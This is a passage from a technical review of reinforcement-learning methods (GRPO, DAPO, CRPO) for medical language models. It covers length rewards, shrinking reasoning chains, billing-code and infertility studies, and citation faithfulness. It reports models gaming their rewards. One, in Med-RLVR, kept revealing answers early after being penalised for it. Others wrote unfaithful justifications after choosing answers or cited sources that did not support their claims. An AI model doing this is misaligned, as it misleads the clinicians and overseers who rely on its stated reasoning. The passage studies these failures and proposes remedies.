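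$$R^{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}\max\left(0,\ 1-\rho\,L/\bar{L}_{\text{easy}}\right) & \text{if the question is easy and the answer correct}\\[2pt] \min\left(1,\ \rho\,L/\bar{L}_{\text{hard}}-1\right) & \text{if the question is hard and the answer wrong}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two averages are running averages of response length, one for easy questions and one for hard questions. The factor ρ is 1 for the most confident responses and 0.5 for the least confident. With ρ = 1, a correct response to an easy question earns 0.5 if it is half the average length, and a wrong response to a hard question earns 0.5 if it is one and a half times the average length. The total reward includes half of each figure.

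Because the averages move during training, neither incentive has a fixed end point. As responses to easy questions get shorter, a response must be shorter still to earn the same reward. This may explain why the final responses were so short. Across six benchmarks, the average length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses fell from 497 to 106 tokens, while accuracy rose by 0.25 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average length fell from 410 to 64 tokens and accuracy fell by 1.13 per cent.

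Rui and colleagues credit the reward for long wrong responses with keeping training stable. In their pilot runs, two methods that only encouraged brevity collapsed. The collapse happened even after they removed the multiple-choice options, which they had first suspected as the cause because a model can output a letter without reasoning. Without the options, the models stopped giving meaningful answers or following instructions. Length rewards may therefore help offset a strong length penalty, even if they do harm when used alone.

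Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) had better results with the penalty that Adly and colleagues abandoned. In *MedPsy*, they trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to run on phones and laptops, using DAPO with groups of 16 and a penalty that grows from 0 at 2,048 tokens to 1 at 4,096. The trained models were more accurate than the Qwen3 models they started from, and their responses were shorter by factors of 1.7 and 3.2. Vitabile and colleagues attribute the shortening mainly to the penalty, though the models had also learned from a much larger medical model.

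Their scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer with reasoning and 0.1 for a wrong answer with reasoning. After the length penalty, a correct response of more than about 3,890 tokens scores less than a short wrong one. This should matter little if few responses get that long, but it could discourage a rare solution that needs the length.

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, count reasoning steps instead of tokens, treating each sentence as a step. They train medical image models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and reduce the reward for responses with fewer than 4 steps or more than 10. The penalty is half a point for a response with 2 steps or 15. A judge model also scores each step, and the reward uses the average of these scores, so adding steps doesn't in itself increase the reward. Averaging could favour a single safe sentence, but the four-step minimum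 discourages this. For one model, average accuracy on five image benchmarks rose from 26.73 to 30.74 per cent. That result is for the whole method, which also penalises early mistakes more heavily, so it doesn't show how much the length term contributed.

A larger example is the 31-billion-parameter model that Hou, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition*. Answers of 20 to 300 words earn a bonus of 0.3, which counts for only 0.06 in the weighted total. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus stays small. A stronger incentive to write more may come from the reward for mentioning key clinical concepts, which works like a recall score and has a weight of 0.5. The length range and a penalty for repetition limit how far a model can exploit it. Hou and colleagues compare finished models,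 so the effect of the length bonus is unknown.

Some medical tasks ask for a list of possible answers, which gives models more incentive to pad. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a length penalty shortened these lists at every strength tested. The penalty also improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but performance on the list tasks fell steeply as the penalty grew.

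## Chain length and reasoning quality in clinical models trained without a length reward

In the medical experiments by Zhu and colleagues, length rewards lowered accuracy, and plain GRPO produced chains averaging only 66 tokens. Other teams that trained medical models without a length reward also got short chains. In several cases the responses shrank during training while accuracy rose, whereas R1-Zero's responses grew during its training in mathematics. The medical models may have dropped either useless text or the reasoning that a doctor would want to check.

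### Medical images with and without reasoning

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, the same small model that Zhu and colleagues used. Their data was OmniMedVQA, a collection of about 89,000 multiple-choice questions on 82,000 images of eight kinds, including CT scans, X-rays and microscope slides. For each question, the model generated four responses, and each response earned one point for following the required format and one for giving the right letter. They trained a separate model on each kind of image and tested each model on all eight kinds.

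Average accuracy was 69.9 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent for the untrained model and 54.1 per cent for models trained by imitation. Response length fell rapidly and then fluctuated. Lai and colleagues suggest that the reward discouraged wordy or unfaithful reasoning. But the reward depended only on the response's format and answer letter, so it could not distinguish faithful reasoning from unfaithful reasoning.

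They then trained a second set of models to output only a letter. Any text outside the answer tags cost these models their reward, so they could not write a reasoning chain. Lai and colleagues ran the same comparison across five types of question, such as identifying anatomy or grading a lesion. Separating the scores on the material each model trained on from the scores on new material gives these averages (in per cent):

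| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of image used in training | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| The other seven kinds | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| Type of question used in training | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| The other four types | 69.5 | 69.5 |

Reasoning did not improve any of these averages. It seems to have lowered accuracy on new kinds of image, except ultrasound, where average accuracy was 57.3 per cent with reasoning and 54.4 per cent without. It made no difference on new types of question.

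Lai and colleagues think that a model trained without worked medical examples falls back on habits learned from everyday pictures and invents details when given a scan. One of their printed responses suggests that a chain may contribute little to the answer. Asked to name the abnormality in an abdominal CT scan, the model wrote that it was "not immediately clear", mentioned a dense mass and chose urinary stones. Two of the other three options were pneumonia and sinusitis, which could be ruled out just by recognising the abdomen.

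### Billing codes for hospital stays

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals according to diagnosis-related groups (DRGs). Each stay gets one of more than 700 DRG codes, based on the main diagnosis or procedure and any complications or other illnesses that make care more costly. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose the code using hospital records from MIMIC, a database where uneven labels had led another model to predict hardly any readmissions.

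The model first imitated 2,362 worked explanations, then trained with GRPO on a fifth of the data, with eight responses per case. The standard reward gave 2 points for the right code, 1.5 for only the right main diagnosis and 0.5 for only the right level of complications. The "balanced" version gave 1 point for either part, and the strict version gave nothing for a partly right code. Each row below changes one thing (scores in per cent, on 26,244 test cases):

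| Version | Accuracy | At least one of eight responses right |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the standard reward | 38.5 | 48.2 |
| DAPO's averaging over all tokens | 40.1 | 48.0 |
| Dr. GRPO's constant divisor | 37.5 | 47.6 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 38.5 | 51.9 |
| Strict reward | 40.1 | 49.1 |
| Balanced reward | 38.1 | 51.3 |
| Penalty for giving the code too early | 35.5 | 52.2 |

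Dr. GRPO's constant divisor performed worst of the loss variants, and its other change, dropping the standard deviation, did not affect accuracy. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Dr. GRPO beat GRPO by three points. With so many test cases, a one-point difference is unlikely to come from the choice of cases, but it could come from chance variation between training runs. The error bars in the billing study cover repeated sampling from a trained model, not repeated training.

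Responses shortened sharply under all three averaging rules, then levelled off. Dr. GRPO's rule does not divide by response length, so normalisation bias is unlikely to be the main cause. The policy gradient alone can shorten responses if incorrect ones tend to be longer.

The strict reward did better than either form of partial credit. The paper suggests that partial credit leads the model to settle too early for easier goals. GRPO's standardisation may add to this. If one of eight responses gets only the main diagnosis right and the other seven earn the same lower reward, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct code would get in its place. Partial credit also didn't help much with the parts it rewarded, since accuracy on the main diagnosis was 52.5 per cent with the standard reward and 52.8 per cent with the strict one.

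During GRPO, the model also often converged on giving the code before the reasoning, although the worked explanations included both orders. An explanation that follows the code can't have helped the model choose it. A penalty for naming a code within the first 50 tokens brought the reasoning forward but lowered accuracy by three points. Accuracy fell to 30.2 per cent when the model was taught to compare three candidate codes before choosing one. The paper's hypothesis is that the model draws on knowledge it can use directly but can't explain well step by step.

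Four physicians in hospital leadership roles rated the final model's explanations in 30 cases. Their median rating was 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy, although the explanations contained occasional factual errors. An explanation written after the decision can evidently still be useful. The physicians did not rate explanations from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether GRPO improved them.

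### Possible reasons for the shortening

The same shortening appeared on written medical questions. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 5,000 medical licensing questions from MedQA. It then applied GRPO to about 5,000 other questions, sampling five answers to each. Imitation produced long chains that went through the options one by one. GRPO made the chains much shorter and often left out intermediate steps.

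The models' responses may get shorter because they drop redundant text. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), a paper on reasoning outside medicine, found that Gemma models wrote longer responses during training, while Qwen models wrote much shorter ones because they stopped repeating themselves. All three medical studies above used Qwen models, so some of the shortening may come from the starting model. The starting model can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B wrote longer responses when Chen and colleagues trained it on mathematics.

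Medical questions may also depend more on recall than on search. *G3PO* (2026) describes factual recall as a large part of medical reasoning benchmarks and suggests that larger models do better partly because they can store more facts. A model that knows which drug treats an infection can answer at once, but it may fail several times before it solves an olympiad problem. Extra tokens add little to the chance of answering a recall question correctly, which fits the results for billing codes and medical images.

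A model may also stop reasoning because it can earn the reward without it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this in *Med-RLVR*, where they used PPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B on MedQA. The model's reasoning was wordy at first and then became concise. Next, the model began to open its thinking section with the answer, and the section shrank drastically. When the team penalised this, the model revealed the answer early in other ways. It later moved its reasoning in front of the thinking section, and finally returned to short explanations inside it.

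Zhang, Liu and colleagues think that the listed options make this shortcut possible and that such questions may need less reasoning than mathematics. They saw none of the self-checking that R1-Zero showed. Yet the model did about as well on MedQA as one trained by imitation to output only the answer. It did about 8 points better on health questions from another benchmark, so it had learned something that carried over to new questions despite the shortcut.

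*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that an audio model's responses shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO. Medical models do not always lose their reasoning in this way. *Beyond Distillation* (2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a simple rule-based reward on sets of 1,200 medical questions. The model wrote its reasoning in numbered steps, although it had no worked solutions to imitate.

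These explanations can all be true at once, and a fall in chain length is consistent with each of them. The order in which the model wrote its output in the billing study is more informative, because it shows that the text meant to justify a code often played no part in choosing it. A more direct test would be to alter a chain partway through and check whether the answer changes.

### Field accuracy and physicians' judgements in infertility care

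Physicians can judge whether a model's reasoning is sound, which can't be determined from its length or the final answer. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) trained OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical language model, on records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. For each patient, the model wrote its reasoning and then filled in five fields: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the assisted-reproduction procedure, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and the starting hormone dose.

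The team compared four methods. The baseline learned by imitation from the physicians' recorded decisions, along with explanations that a language model had written by following examples from specialists. The other three methods started from this baseline. One added written guidelines to the prompt and told the model to use them only when unsure. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. The last was GRPO, with groups of five and this reward:

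$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}}+0.3\,r_{\text{procedure}}+0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}}+0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

A dose within 25 international units of the recorded one earned full marks, and one within 50 earned half. The reasoning earned nothing, and neither did the diagnosis, which was too long and varied for a simple rule to score. The results on 821 test cases were:

| Measure | Imitation | Guidelines in the prompt | DPO | GRPO |
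|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Procedure | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of these three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Diagnosis fully matched | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Average dose error (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

Two specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written which response. They rated the imitation and GRPO models from 1 to 5. They also chose the best of three responses, which were one from each model and the plan from the patient's chart. A language model had drafted the reasoning for the charted plan, and specialists had edited it.

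| Judgement | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of the treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Chosen as the best response | 51.2% | 26.2% |
| Responses with a hallucination | 18.5% | 15.0% |

The specialists chose the charted plan in the remaining 22.6 per cent of cases. Liu, Long and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean the models are better than physicians, since the models' responses were more complete than the brief plans in the charts.

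They call the divergence between field accuracy and the physicians' judgements an "alignment paradox". They attribute it to the reward covering only the final fields, so that nothing in GRPO training rewarded preserving the reasoning behind them. The feasibility ratings also hardly depended on whether the dose, regimen or procedure matched the record. The specialists seem to have judged each plan as a whole, and a reward for separate fields can't measure that overall quality.

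The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the divergence is weak. GRPO's average accuracy was less than half a point above the baseline's, and it did slightly worse on the drug regimen and the dose, both of which the reward covered. Its gain on the choice of procedure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither were the differences in the ratings for reasoning (adjusted P = 0.07) and feasibility (adjusted P = 0.06).

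The specialists' preference for the baseline is clearer. They favoured it over GRPO in 66.2 per cent of direct comparisons (adjusted P < 0.001), but one did so in 77.5 per cent and the other in only 54 per cent. Their ratings matched only 41 per cent of the time, though they were nearly always within a point of each other.

Liu, Long and colleagues also point to a fall in GRPO's F1 score, from 0.721 to 0.687, for patients whose treatment involved injecting sperm directly into the egg. They suspect that the model missed the relevant semen results because these appeared only in free-text notes. The lower score doesn't depend on the specialists' opinions, but it is a loss of field accuracy, so it isn't evidence that accuracy and reasoning diverge.

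The reward may not be the only cause of the lower ratings. The GRPO model also trained on an extra selection of 1,678 examples, which gave more weight to rare cases and to those that were difficult for the baseline. Despite the lower ratings, the specialists found fewer hallucinations in the GRPO model's responses. Most of the 67 hallucinations they flagged in the two models were harmless, but they judged ten to be potentially unsafe.

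### Rewarding faithful and thorough reasoning

In *Clinical-R1*, Gu and colleagues tried to correct the compression they had seen by also rewarding the way the model reasoned. Their method, Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), keeps GRPO's advantage formula but changes the reward:

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{reasoning}}+0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The reasoning term gives 1 point if the response has separate parts for a quick first impression, a systematic analysis and a conclusion. It gives another half point if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency term is the share of tokens that the scoring rule counts as relevant. This term discourages lapses into another language.

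Reasoning and consistency together are worth at most 2 of the 12 points. But when all five responses are right or all five are wrong, they determine the update, as a small length term would.

To measure the effect, the team asked two language models to count features of each response. On MedQA, the averages per response were:

| Training | Accuracy | Sound medical claims | Hallucinations | Times the model backtracked |
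|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GRPO | 50.4% | 6.85 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| CRPO | 52.4% | 9.28 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 51.1% | 11.09 | 0.81 | 2.34 |
| Imitation, then CRPO | 53.1% | 12.95 | 0.76 | 3.29 |

After imitation training, the CRPO model's chains ended up shorter than the imitation model's but longer than the GRPO model's. Longer chains have room for more claims, so making more claims doesn't by itself show better reasoning. But padding should not have reduced hallucinations. Without imitation training, the GRPO model made 5.7 sound claims for each hallucination, while the CRPO model made 8.8, close to the untrained model's 9.2. With imitation training, the GRPO model made 13.7 and the CRPO model made 17.0. Even so, every trained version produced more hallucinations per response than the untrained model.

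Accuracy improved more on MedMCQA, which was not part of the training. After imitation, accuracy there was 58.1 per cent with CRPO and 48.9 per cent with GRPO. CRPO was also more accurate on MedXpertQA, but the GRPO version made more claims that were sound, 12.07 against 10.66. The two methods used different layouts, so some of the differences may come from the layout and not the reward. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CRPO training can be unstable and that people still need to check the language models' counts. A rule that looks for a reference back to the analysis can't establish that the conclusion depended on that analysis.

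In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts, then write a cited summary of the evidence and an answer. They checked each claim against its source. When GRPO rewarded only the answer, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent. But the share of claims that had no citation, or cited a source that didn't support them, rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent, as the model learned to answer from memory and add a justification afterwards.

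Their remedy gives a correct answer accuracy points only if every claim in the summary passes a check by a second model, which estimates whether the cited source supports the claim. A small penalty for each search discourages the agent from collecting citations in the hope that one will support the claim. With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7 per cent and accuracy was 75.1 per cent.

This is stronger evidence than the infertility study that training for correct answers can make justifications worse, because the change was much larger and the accuracy figures are averages over three training runs. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the citations in the final test, so the improvement did not come only from learning to satisfy the training checker. However, a claim can match its source without having influenced the answer, so the check shows whether sources support the summary but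 not how the model reached its decision.

### New ability or more frequent correct answers

When accuracy rises, the model may have learned to answer questions it couldn't answer before, or it may just be getting questions right more often that it already got right occasionally. Jeddi and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by comparing a model's accuracy in one attempt with its chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. They used multiple-choice questions made from each of the twelve medical image tasks in MedMNIST-v2.

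They also tested how much useful information each model's image encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, had captured by training a simple classifier on its output. On blood cells, the classifier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct without further training was right 96.2 per cent of the time, but the model itself chose the right option only 13.2 per cent of the time. The encoder had captured the necessary information, but the model couldn't turn it into an answer. OctoMed, a version trained by imitation on medical data, scored 76.0 per cent, while QoQ-Med, a version trained with reinforcement learning, scored only 14.0 per cent.

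OctoMed and QoQ-Med learned from different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The team therefore ran its own reinforcement learning on three of the tasks, starting from both the untrained model and OctoMed. Single-attempt accuracy rose on the training task and often on closely related ones. The gain was limited by how often the starting model had found the right answer within 16 attempts. On very different images, single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, and success within 16 attempts sometimes fell, especially without the medical imitation training.

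Jeddi and colleagues conclude that imitation widens the range of questions a model can answer, while reinforcement learning makes it more reliable within that range. They then applied reinforcement learning to OctoMed with 8,000 questions from PMC-VQA, and its average accuracy over six medical image benchmarks rose from 62.2 to 64.9 per cent. Imitation had already raised the average by more, from 56.5 to 62.2 per cent. These averages don't show how much the models used the images. Zafar and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on text alone can do as well on such benchmarks.

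Getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is a generous measure of ability on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would achieve this 99 per cent of the time with four options and 88 per cent with eight. A fall in this measure may therefore mean only that the model's guesses vary less.

The billing study is more convincing on this point, because eight random guesses among 700 codes would include the right one only about 1 per cent of the time. In one experiment, the model learned by imitation from half of the 236,192 training cases and by GRPO from the rest. GRPO raised accuracy from 44.6 to 52.8 per cent but lowered the chance of at least one correct code in eight attempts from 75.3 to 64.2 per cent. The model became better at picking a code it could already produce, but some correct codes became too rare to appear in eight attempts. For billing, the gain in accuracy matters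 more, since a hospital normally uses only the first code.

When trained on the coding task with GRPO alone, the Qwen2.5 models quickly learned the layout but failed to produce correct codes, so there were no correct responses to reinforce. When imitation training came first, accuracy after GRPO rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples imitated. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* therefore suggests that, for tasks like this, more imitation training may be a better use of data and computing time than more reinforcement learning.
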